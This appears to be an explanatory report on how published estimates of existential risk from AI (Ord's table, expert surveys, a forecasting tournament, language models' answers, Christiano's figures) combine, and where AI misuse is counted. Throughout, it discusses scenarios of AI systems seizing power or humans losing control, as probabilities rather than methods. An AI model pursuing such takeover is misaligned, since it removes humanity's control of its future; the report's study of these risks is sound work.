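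Whether a row in Ord's table is conditional matters more when readers combine it with their own estimates for the other rows. Suppose someone thinks AI takeover has a 60% chance and would come before any engineered pandemic, but otherwise agrees with Ord. If Ord's 3.3% for pandemics is conditional on no takeover, this person's unconditional figure should be 40% of that, or 1.3%. If the 3.3% is unconditional, Ord's corresponding conditional figure is 3.7%, and 40% of that is 1.5%. Either way, using 3.3% unchanged would more than double this person's estimate of the risk.

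### Appendix D and the size of the risks

Appendix D of *The Precipice* deals with how risks combine. The philosopher Adam Elga co-wrote a study of a counterintuitive effect that arises when several risks threaten survival together. He says Ord notes in the appendix that the effect makes little difference when all the risks are very close to zero.

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, with chances s₁ and s₂ of surviving each, so its chance of surviving both is s₁ × s₂. Reducing the first risk by a small amount d raises that chance by d × s₂, while reducing the second by d raises it by d × s₁. The same reduction therefore achieves more when applied to the larger risk, because it is multiplied by the higher chance of surviving the smaller one.

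With takeover at 60% and misuse at 30%, taking one percentage point off takeover adds 0.7 points to overall survival, while taking one off misuse adds 0.4. The gap is much smaller in Ord's table. If engineered pandemics are the only other danger, taking one point off AI risk adds 0.97 points to survival and taking one off pandemic risk adds 0.90, so the AI reduction is about 7% better. Elga calls the difference modest for risks with a survival probability above 90%. In an example where one risk has a survival probability of 80%, he puts the advantage of working on it at about 24%.

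Eliminating a risk shows the same pattern. In the example with a 60% risk of takeover and a 30% risk of misuse, removing takeover would cut the total from 72% to 30%, a fall of 42 points. Removing misuse would cut it to 60%, a fall of 12. Takeover is twice as likely as misuse when each acts alone, but removing it lowers the total three and a half times as much. Removing AI from Ord's table, with the rows treated as independent, would cut the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, a fall of 9.1 points, which is close to the 10% the table gives for AI.

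Correlation also matters less when the risks are small. Independent risks of 10% from AI and 3.3% from pandemics combine to 13.0%. The total would be 13.3% if the two never threatened the same future, and 10% if pandemics threatened only futures that AI would have ended anyway. For risks of 60% and 30%, the total could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. A table with a 60% row therefore needs to be more careful than one like Ord's in specifying how its risks relate to each other.

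### Where AI misuse might be

The largest uncertainty about the table for present purposes is the scope of "unaligned artificial intelligence". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that the phrase could cover much more than AI systems that seize power against their operators' wishes. It could include systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator, or systems that serve values people hold now but would reject on reflection, as well as mistakes and structural risks. Aird sees three possibilities:

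- (A) The 10% covers all of these.
- (B) It covers some of them, and Ord thinks the rest are negligible.
- (C) It covers some of them, and the rest are a real danger that he didn't estimate directly.

Ord's discussion in the book is mostly about an AI system seizing control. He also says that its builders may have aims "such as winning wars or maximising profits", and later lists the deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI among the "other threats". He adds that experts disagree about which of the threats poses the greatest existential risk. That makes (B) hard to believe, since a danger that some experts might rank first is hardly negligible. Aird also doubts (B), because the table includes a risk as small as one in a billion.

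Ord's later comments suggest that he meant the AI row fairly narrowly. In the interview he explained the 10% as the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself and then loses control of the future. In his 2024 talk he said the book had focused on the classic scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, in which an AI agent pursues its own ends. A review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes the danger as a superhuman system whose goals don't coincide with human flourishing. This evidence favours (C), though not decisively. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would also leave nearly everyone without control of the future, and one could call that system unaligned with humanity even if it was perfectly aligned with the dictator.

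Some kinds of misuse could be in other rows.

| Row | Misuse it might include | Whole row |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | People seizing power with AI that obeys them | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | An attack with a pathogen designed with AI's help | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | A permanent dictatorship maintained by AI | 2% |
| None | Anything Ord did not estimate | No figure |

The case is strongest for engineered pandemics. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had in mind laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, biological warfare, and terrorist groups or cults that want to kill everyone. He attributed little of the risk to research accidents, because an escaped pathogen would probably not differ enough from its wild relatives to kill everybody. Most of the risk in this row therefore comes from deliberate attacks, and his description does not exclude attackers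 who use AI. In the 2024 talk, Ord discussed language models that help bad actors engineer pathogens as part of the pandemics topic, before he turned to AI. He said they would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed these abilities, but he saw this as speeding up the existing spread of biotechnology to less skilled people.

The "other" row could include an AI-enabled dictatorship because it covers dystopian scenarios. If Ord counted it there, he gave it at most a 1 in 50 chance, and probably less, since that figure also covers nanotechnology and three other dangers. He is unlikely to have counted AI misuse under unforeseen risks, because he mentioned it by name.

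Ord's table has no row for AI misuse, and readers can't work out a figure for it from the other rows. The omission doesn't mean the risk is zero. Adding a row would require deciding which misuse scenarios the existing rows already include.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons with Ord's critics. In a 2020 response to the book, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next 100 years at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure. According to Aird's database, Fodor's estimate covers a single route to catastrophe and excludes misuse and competition between powerful AI systems. If Ord's 10% includes those risks, the two estimates differ partly because they measure different things, though the excluded risks would have to be very large to explain a factor of 200.

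### Risks that make other risks worse

Ord assigns each catastrophe to its main cause. In the forum exchange about nuclear war and supervolcanoes, he said he had not included these risks' roles as risk factors, meaning the ways they make other catastrophes more likely. He gave the example of being on the brink of nuclear war, which would affect existential risk even if the war never happened. Two nuclear powers in that position might, for instance, rush an unsafe AI system into service. If that system took over, the catastrophe would belong in the AI row.

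In the book, Ord estimates some risk factors separately. He guesses that the total risk would fall by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, if the great powers were certain not to fight each other in the next hundred years. The rows for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and so on already include these points, so adding a row for great-power war would count them twice.

Climate change has both kinds of figure. The figure in its row of the table is 0.1%. Aird's database also records Ord's very rough guess, from the interview, that a century without climate change would have between 0.1 and 1 percentage points less existential risk, partly because international tension would fall and the people now working on the climate could turn to other dangers. Removing a cause can therefore reduce total risk by several times the figure in its row. When risks are independent, removing one reduces the total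 by less than the figure in its row, though only slightly less in the case of AI above. AI misuse could also add to risk indirectly, for example if a cyberattack carried out with AI started a nuclear war, and a figure for catastrophes caused directly by misuse might miss this.

### Changes since 2020

Ord gave no new numbers in *The Precipice Revisited*. He said that none of the four main risks he reviewed had changed much relative to the rounding in his estimates. Climate risk had fallen because emissions were on a lower path than the worst scenarios assumed and scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire, and funding for arms control was collapsing. He described developments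 in pandemic and AI risk as mixed.

He thought competition between the largest technology companies had worsened the outlook for AI risk and that governments' new interest had improved it. The move to language models had both good and bad effects. These models are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on in the book no longer applied directly, and they had absorbed a great deal about human values from their training text. But people could probably build powerful agents out of them.

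The 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century is now the most dated part of the AI row, and many readers in 2026 would put it much higher. Someone who considers such AI certain to arrive, and keeps Ord's 20% for losing control of the future if it does, would put the AI row at 20% instead of 10%. The rows' probabilities would then sum to 29%, or combine to 27% if the risks were independent. Aird notes that Ord may have meant the 20% only for a transition within the next 100 years and might have given another figure for a later one. Ord's figure could also depend on whether the transition came in ten years or in ninety.

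## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Ord's table gives one person's estimates, and readers have to work out from his remarks whether each one is conditional or unconditional. Survey estimates are easier to classify because every respondent answers the same written question. But the published number is usually a median, and medians don't add and multiply the way each respondent's own probabilities should.

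### Shares given an AI catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. The results came out in 2021. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and give the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other".

| Scenario | What it covered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10–12.5% |
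| Influence-seeking AI | Many systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, push humans out of control | 10–12.5% |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence | 10–12.5% |
| War | A war between people that would not have been an existential catastrophe without developments in AI | 10–12.5% |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, except in a war that AI brought about | 10–12.5% |
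| Other | Anything else | 20% |

These percentages are conditional on a catastrophe occurring. Each researcher's six answers should add up to 100%, but the medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. This can happen even when every researcher's answers add up to 100%. Suppose there are only three scenarios, and three researchers each put 80% on a different one and 10% on each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 10%, and the medians add up to 30%.

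The researchers disagreed about which scenarios were likely. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher, while 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The medians for the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of the researchers' totals for those three was 50%.

The means are the better choice for shares that need to add up, because averages of numbers that sum to 100 also sum to 100. The means were between 15% and 18% for the five named scenarios and 25% for "other", for a total between 100% and 115%. The excess could come from rounding and from skipped questions. Researchers were told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a slightly different group.

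The misuse row is narrower than this report's definition of misuse. If a government used AI weapons to conquer the world in a war that developments in AI had started, the catastrophe would go in the war row. But the war row also includes cases that aren't misuse, such as a nuclear war that began because AI had undermined deterrence. The full share for misuse is therefore between the misuse row alone and the two rows combined, or about 15% to 36% using the means.

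The survey also defined "due to AI" very broadly, to cover any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one. The survey's designers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents may not have read the definition that way. Counting such cases lowers the share of catastrophes "due to AI" that result from misuse.

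### From those shares to a probability

A 15% share for misuse is compatible with a total risk of 0.1% or 90%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, reports that respondents gave a median probability of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying 10% by the share for misuse gives an unconditional probability of between 1% and 2% for a catastrophe caused by misuse.

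This is only a rough figure, because the product of two averages can be far from the average of the products. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 1% and the share from misuse at 90%, and another puts them at 50% and 10%. Their unconditional probabilities for misuse are 0.9% and 5%, which average about 3%. Multiplying the average total (25.5%) by the average share (50%) gives nearly 13%. Calculating the actual average requires each respondent's own pair of answers.

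The blog post first describes the 10% as the chance of an AI-related catastrophe and later as the chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. These probabilities differ because respondents attributed only about half of the risk to misaligned AI, and an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction.

Shares also make it hard to track opinion over time. Sixty-nine percent of the respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. They may have come to think that the scenario was less plausible or, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett pointed out, that something else would probably happen first.

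### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of a much larger group with less interest in AI safety. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey for the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

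That was one of three versions of the question, and each researcher saw only one. Every researcher also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
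| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The general question measures total risk from AI, including misuse, with no time limit. The question about control comes close to measuring the unconditional probability of misaligned takeover. The last question is conditional because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point.

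The survey's best-known forecast, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, has a similar condition. Respondents assumed that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast excludes futures in which a war or a pandemic stops research first. Multiplying it by a conditional risk gives a probability that still depends on that assumption, as Ord's 10% may.

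AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a 2024 round whose results are still to come, so the 2023 figures are the latest in the series. They predate most of the progress that a researcher in late 2026 would have in mind.

### A part larger than the whole

Respondents gave a median probability of 10% for extinction caused by an inability to control AI, and 5% for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The mean was also 3.2 percentage points higher for the narrower question. Both questions described the outcome in the same words, and an inability to control AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so the narrower probability can't logically exceed the general one.

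No researcher answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. The difference between the groups still needs explaining. Medians don't have to add up, but if every researcher would assign the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one, the median for the narrower event should also be no higher, apart from chance differences between the two random samples.

Chance does not explain the 3.2-point gap between the means very well. Based on the sample sizes and the spread of the answers, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points, so random groups with the same average would seldom differ by this much. If the answers were coherent, the mean for loss of control would be no higher than the mean for the general question. The previous year's survey also had a higher mean for loss of control (20.5%) than for the general question (15.7%), although each question had only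 about 150 answers.

The wording must therefore have affected the answers, and it could plausibly have done so in at least two ways. First, a specific mechanism is easier to imagine than a vague one. Respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of their own route to extinction, and some will think of none, while the narrower question gives them one. Psychologists call the general effect unpacking, in which people often give a described part of an event more probability than they had allowed for it when judging the whole event.

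Alternatively, some respondents may have answered a conditional question. They could have taken "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given and estimated only the chance that it leads to extinction. That chance, P(extinction ∣ loss of control), can easily be higher than the total risk. If loss of control has a 20% chance and leads to extinction or disempowerment half the time, the unconditional figure is 10% and the conditional one is 50%. Only a few respondents would need to read the question this way to raise the mean by three points.

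The doubling of the median overstates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are both popular. For the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, slightly too few to bring the median up to 10%. For the control question, 51% did, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The means, which rose by about a fifth, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

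Effects of this size are common in the survey. Half the respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first method put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

The risk from misuse therefore can't be calculated by subtraction. Subtracting the risk from loss of control from total risk should leave misuse and any remaining pathways, but the result is −5 percentage points using the medians and −3.2 using the means. Elsewhere, the survey covers misuse only in questions about how concerned respondents were. In their answers, 73% reported substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% reported the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.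 Grace and colleagues note that a scenario might cause concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't distinguish between the two.

Risk categories can also overlap without one containing the other. A smaller survey from 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, had separate questions about existential risk from too little technical safety research and from misaligned AI. A future in which neglected research leads to a misaligned system falls under both, so adding the two answers would count it twice. The survey's designer expected some respondents to give a lower figure for the first question because they thought misalignment might be fatal even after an enormous research effort.

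### Separate causes and a total

Two older projects collected estimates of the risk from each of several causes and of the total risk, as in Ord's table. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. These are the medians for human extinction.

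| Cause | Extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| Overall | 19% |

The eight causes add up to 17.6%. "All wars" already includes nuclear wars, so the sum without double counting is 16.6%, or less if some of the nanotechnology weapons are used in wars. The survey's total is higher than the sum of its causes, unlike Ord's, which was lower. An incomplete list would have that effect, and several participants named dangers that weren't on it, including a totalitarian world government and disasters caused by climate change. The medians could also fail to add up for the same reason as in the 2020 survey.

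These figures are unconditional probabilities of extinction by each cause. The AI row gives the same probability, 5%, for at least a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that participants expected that if a superintelligent AI killed a billion people, it would kill everyone. The heading "killed by superintelligent AI" doesn't specify whether a person was directing it, so misuse can't be separated from other causes. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some of those blanks meant zero.

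The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was more elaborate. It ran from June to October 2022, and the results came out in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups of participants as experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Williams counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

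Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Another question was about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
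| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The total is about 13% higher than the sum of the causes' medians for catastrophe, and more than twice as high for extinction. Some of the difference may be risk from causes the table doesn't list, but most of it could also come from using medians. If several forecasters each worry about a different cause and dismiss the others, every cause will have a tiny median even though everyone's total is substantial. This mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of confusion than the one in the AI Impacts survey, where the medians were in the wrong order.

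AI's share of the extinction risk is hard to determine because the estimates for individual causes don't add up to the separately estimated total. AI makes up 81% of the sum of those estimates but only 38% of the total, more than half of which is not assigned to any cause.

Each row is an unconditional probability with a deadline. Williams describes the forecasts as "all-things-considered" estimates, for which participants had to make their own assumptions about future policy. Participants weren't supposed to assume that the other catastrophes had been ruled out. With a total as small as 1%, that assumption would barely change the figures. The tournament's AI experts gave higher figures of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, but even these would change little.

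### A condition that changed the question

In a follow-up survey, some tournament participants gave forecasts on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% in the same people's unconditional forecasts of extinction caused by AI. Hadshar concludes that this assumption more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk from AI.

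Another difference is that the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction without mentioning a cause. Taken literally, the follow-up's 1% covers extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and is the same as the superforecasters' unconditional total. The respondents probably had AI in mind, since the question had just mentioned it, but the factor of four depends on that assumption.

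Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had been settled. The superforecasters and the experts had done about equally well overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. This underestimation matters for the low estimates of AI risk, because one of the main arguments for them was that sufficiently advanced systems might not arrive in time.

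### Where AI-assisted pathogens were counted

A terrorist releasing a virus designed with AI is a standard example of misuse. In the tournament, this case could fall under both the engineered-pathogen questions, which were defined by the weapon, and the AI questions, which were defined by whether AI was the cause. Some teams listed bioweapons among the ways AI could kill everyone, so at least some participants counted an AI-designed plague as an AI catastrophe. Adding the probabilities for the two categories could therefore count the same catastrophe twice.

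The opposite error is also possible. The tournament included questions about engineered pathogens in general and about particular routes, which were laboratory leaks and attacks by states or non-state actors. The biorisk experts gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters for the overall danger from pathogens, but similar estimates for the particular routes. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of a route not covered by these questions, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose. An AI would probably not count as a "non-state actor", which the organisers defined as a person, group or organisation.

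Most human attacks with AI-designed pathogens probably went into the pathogen row, because they were primarily pathogen attacks. Other kinds of misuse, such as seizing power with AI, would be counted, in the AI row, only if they killed nearly everyone, so the tournament did not cover a permanent dictatorship over billions of living people.

The organisers asked about pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion, because they feared that written debates about deadly pathogens would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey. They put the probability of extinction from engineered and natural pathogens combined at 1.01%, compared with 0.012% for the superforecasters.

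Crowd forecasts on the public website Metaculus have a similar problem with headings. Hadshar cites a 3.99% probability that an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100. That probability is unconditional, but "failure-mode" suggests a malfunction and would presumably exclude an AI system that worked exactly as a terrorist wanted.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

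The newer surveys mostly ask for totals or for opinions about priorities. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the panel's median expert expects AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". This forecast is about AI's overall impact and does not divide risk by cause.

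In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit of leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. These estimates cover every cause, including those unrelated to AI, and one respondent said that most of their figure came from nuclear war and similar effects of technological progress. Respondents leaned strongly towards spending more on the danger of humans seizing power with AI, and slightly towards spending less on misaligned takeover. This doesn't imply that they thought misuse more likely, since at least one of them had focused on whatever seemed most neglected.

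Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a survey with an explicit condition. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members answered the general question from the AI Impacts survey with this condition added: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number.

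Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The added sentence makes the answer conditional on governments and others largely leaving AI companies alone. Suppose someone answers 70%, thinks there is an even chance of serious intervention, and would put the risk at 20% with such intervention. Their unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20%, or 45%. Ord similarly estimated the risk at 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 overall. According to Astral Codex Ten, the safety researchers surveyed in 2020 likewise gave a higher estimate, about 25% instead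 of 10%, when assuming no directed effort to prevent a catastrophe.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the clause may have pushed estimates up compared with the AI researchers' median of 5%. But it probably matters more that these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and that they answered more than two years later. Nobody answered the question without the clause, so it's unclear how much of the gap it explains. The question also covers any catastrophe that AI advances cause, so it doesn't provide a separate estimate for misuse.

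In a 2026 survey, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked 111 national security practitioners and policymakers to compare the risk with a level they would accept, rather than to give a probability. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% placed the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives the corresponding result for loss of control as "over half". These results cannot be converted into probabilities, because a person who will accept a 1% risk and estimates it at 2% gives the same answer as one who will accept 20% and estimates it at 50%.

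### Language models' answers

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%.

Kauk doesn't treat these as independent judgments. The models' training data probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Their developers have also shaped how they answer. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, and the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. The study is evidence about what language models output when asked this question, and adds little to what the human surveys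 show about the risk.

The prompt also included a four-option question about the most likely primary cause of the catastrophe, if it occurred. Loss of control made up 88% of the answers, competitive pressure between developers or states 10%, failures within organisations 1%, and malicious use 0%.

The models each picked one cause and gave no probability for the others, so this last figure does not mean that malicious use has zero probability of being the cause, given a catastrophe. Suppose every model puts 40% on loss of control, 30% on malicious use, 20% on competition and 10% on organisations. They would all name loss of control, and malicious use would get 0% of the answers despite its 30% share. With a total risk of 10%, that share would be an unconditional probability of 3%. As long as malicious use is never the leading cause, its share could be anything up to just under half.

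### Which surveys give a figure for misuse

Only the 2020 survey asked for the probability of misuse specifically. Converting the answer to an unconditional probability requires a second estimate from the same respondents.

| Survey | Condition in the question | Kind of figure | Can readers recover an unconditional figure for misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | None, apart from the deadline of 2100 | Unconditional, by cause | No, the AI row doesn't separate it |
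| AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | An existential catastrophe due to AI has occurred | Share given catastrophe | Roughly, at 1–2%, leaving out misuse in wars that AI brought about |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | None, apart from the deadline | Unconditional, by cause | No, misuse is spread over several rows |
| Tournament follow-up, 2022 | AGI arrives by 2070 | Total extinction risk | No |
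| AI researchers, 2023: general question | None | Total risk from AI | No, and subtracting loss of control gives a negative number |
| AI researchers, 2023: loss of control | None intended | Unconditional, takeover only | No |
| AI researchers, 2023: long-run effects | High-level machine intelligence exists | Total risk of an extremely bad effect | No |
| Existential-risk summit, 2026 | None, apart from the deadline of 2100 | Total risk from all causes | No |
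| Harvard audience, 2026 | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Total risk from AI | No |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | None | Comparison with an acceptable level | No |
| Language models, 2026 (not a survey of people) | None for the total; a catastrophe has occurred for the cause | Total risk, and the single likeliest cause | No |

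## Individual probability-of-doom figures

Unlike most of the surveys, some individual forecasters divide their estimates by pathway. They also explain their numbers in their own words, which often shows whether a figure is conditional.

Most of the well-known figures, such as the one quoted for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, are single numbers that don't separate misuse from other causes. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that the people it lists use different definitions of doom and often give no time horizon. The chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, includes a similar warning and adds that only some of the estimates are conditional.

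### Paul Christiano's three totals

People often asked Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for his probability of a really bad outcome from AI. In 2023 he answered several versions of the question in one post. In his answers, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
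| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% extinction for other reasons, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

Christiano's 15% and 7% are both unconditional probabilities, and they add up to his total of 22%. He defines the 7% as the chance that the AI humans build doesn't take over but a later one does, so it already includes the chance of surviving the first stage. If the 7% applied only to the 85% of futures that survive the first stage, it would add about 6 points, and the total would be about 21%. The probability of a later takeover given survival of the first stage is 7 ÷ 85, or about 8%.

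The 46% can be broken down the same way. Takeover accounts for 22 percentage points, which leaves 24 for everything else. If every takeover happens within the ten years, the probability of those other outcomes given no takeover is 24/78, or about 31%. When asked about the timing, Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI, so the assumption is nearly right.

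| Cause | Unconditional | Conditional on survival, in this order | Share given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 22% | 22% | 48% |
| Extinction for other reasons | 9% | 12% | 20% |
| Other irreversible failures | 15% | 22% | 33% |

Christiano doesn't specify the order of events. A war over AI could easily come before any takeover, in which case the middle column would change and the other two would stay the same.

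Someone who saw only Christiano's 46% might think it was his probability of an AI takeover, which he puts at 22%. One commenter made the opposite mistake, thinking that his figure for the broad outcome was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter's own figure for that outcome was 80–90%.

The post doesn't give a figure for misuse. Terrorism is in the 9% and a deliberately imposed dictatorship would be in the 15%, but those figures also include wars nobody wanted and what Christiano calls "driving ourselves crazy". Some of these disasters may not be due to AI. If AI and other technologies speed up change so much that something else kills everyone, he wouldn't call that dying from AI. So misuse accounts for at most 24 percentage points.

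By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, and he later said he had been imprecise in assuming that, outside takeovers, the chance of most people dying was about the same as the chance of extinction. A war that killed 60% of people and left the rest to recover would count toward the 20% but not the 46%. As a commenter pointed out, the 11% covers only deaths within ten years. Dividing it by 22% gives 50%, which can understate the share of takeovers that kill most people. If slower takeovers killed most people in another 3% of futures, the share would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%.

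It is unclear whether Christiano's 46% estimate is conditional on someone building powerful AI. He measures time from when powerful AI is built but doesn't give the chance that anyone will build it. He may have thought this practically certain, or he may have been assuming it. If he was assuming it and would have put the chance at 90%, the unconditional estimate would be about 41%.

Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. The difference between 7% and 8% therefore doesn't matter in practice, and even the gap between 24% and 31% is smaller than the day-to-day variation in his answers. The conversions are still worth doing, because multiplying the wrong pair of numbers adds an error to already imprecise estimates.

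Another commenter used Christiano's totals to compare how much of each person's probability of doom was extinction by 2050. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, a share of at least 75%. The commenter put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, a share of 17%. Christiano's share is at most about 43% (20 ÷ 46), and probably less, because his 20% is for the death of most people, which isn't extinction, and powerful AI might arrive too late for the 2050 deadline. Buterin and the commenter almost agree about extinction by 2050, although the commenter's probability of doom is five times Buterin's.

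### How much prevention the figures assume

Christiano told a reader that he had taken everything into account in his numbers, including people's best efforts to prevent a catastrophe. The numbers are therefore comparable to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 rather than his business-as-usual estimate of 1 in 3.

He also suggested a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort. He first compared this with 22% with realistic efforts, but then said the 50% was for AI systems built by humans, so the matching figure was the 15%, which he described as unconditional. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, "conditioned on nothing else going wrong".

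Christiano's last phrase could mean that the estimate is conditional on survival or that it is a stand-alone probability. Either way, multiplying the 80–90% by the chance that nothing else goes wrong would not give his 22%, because the higher figure also assumes no prevention effort and has no time limit. He doubted that a world with no prevention effort was "a fully coherent counterfactual", because nobody can cleanly separate voluntary safety work from regulation or from ordinary attempts to make a good product.

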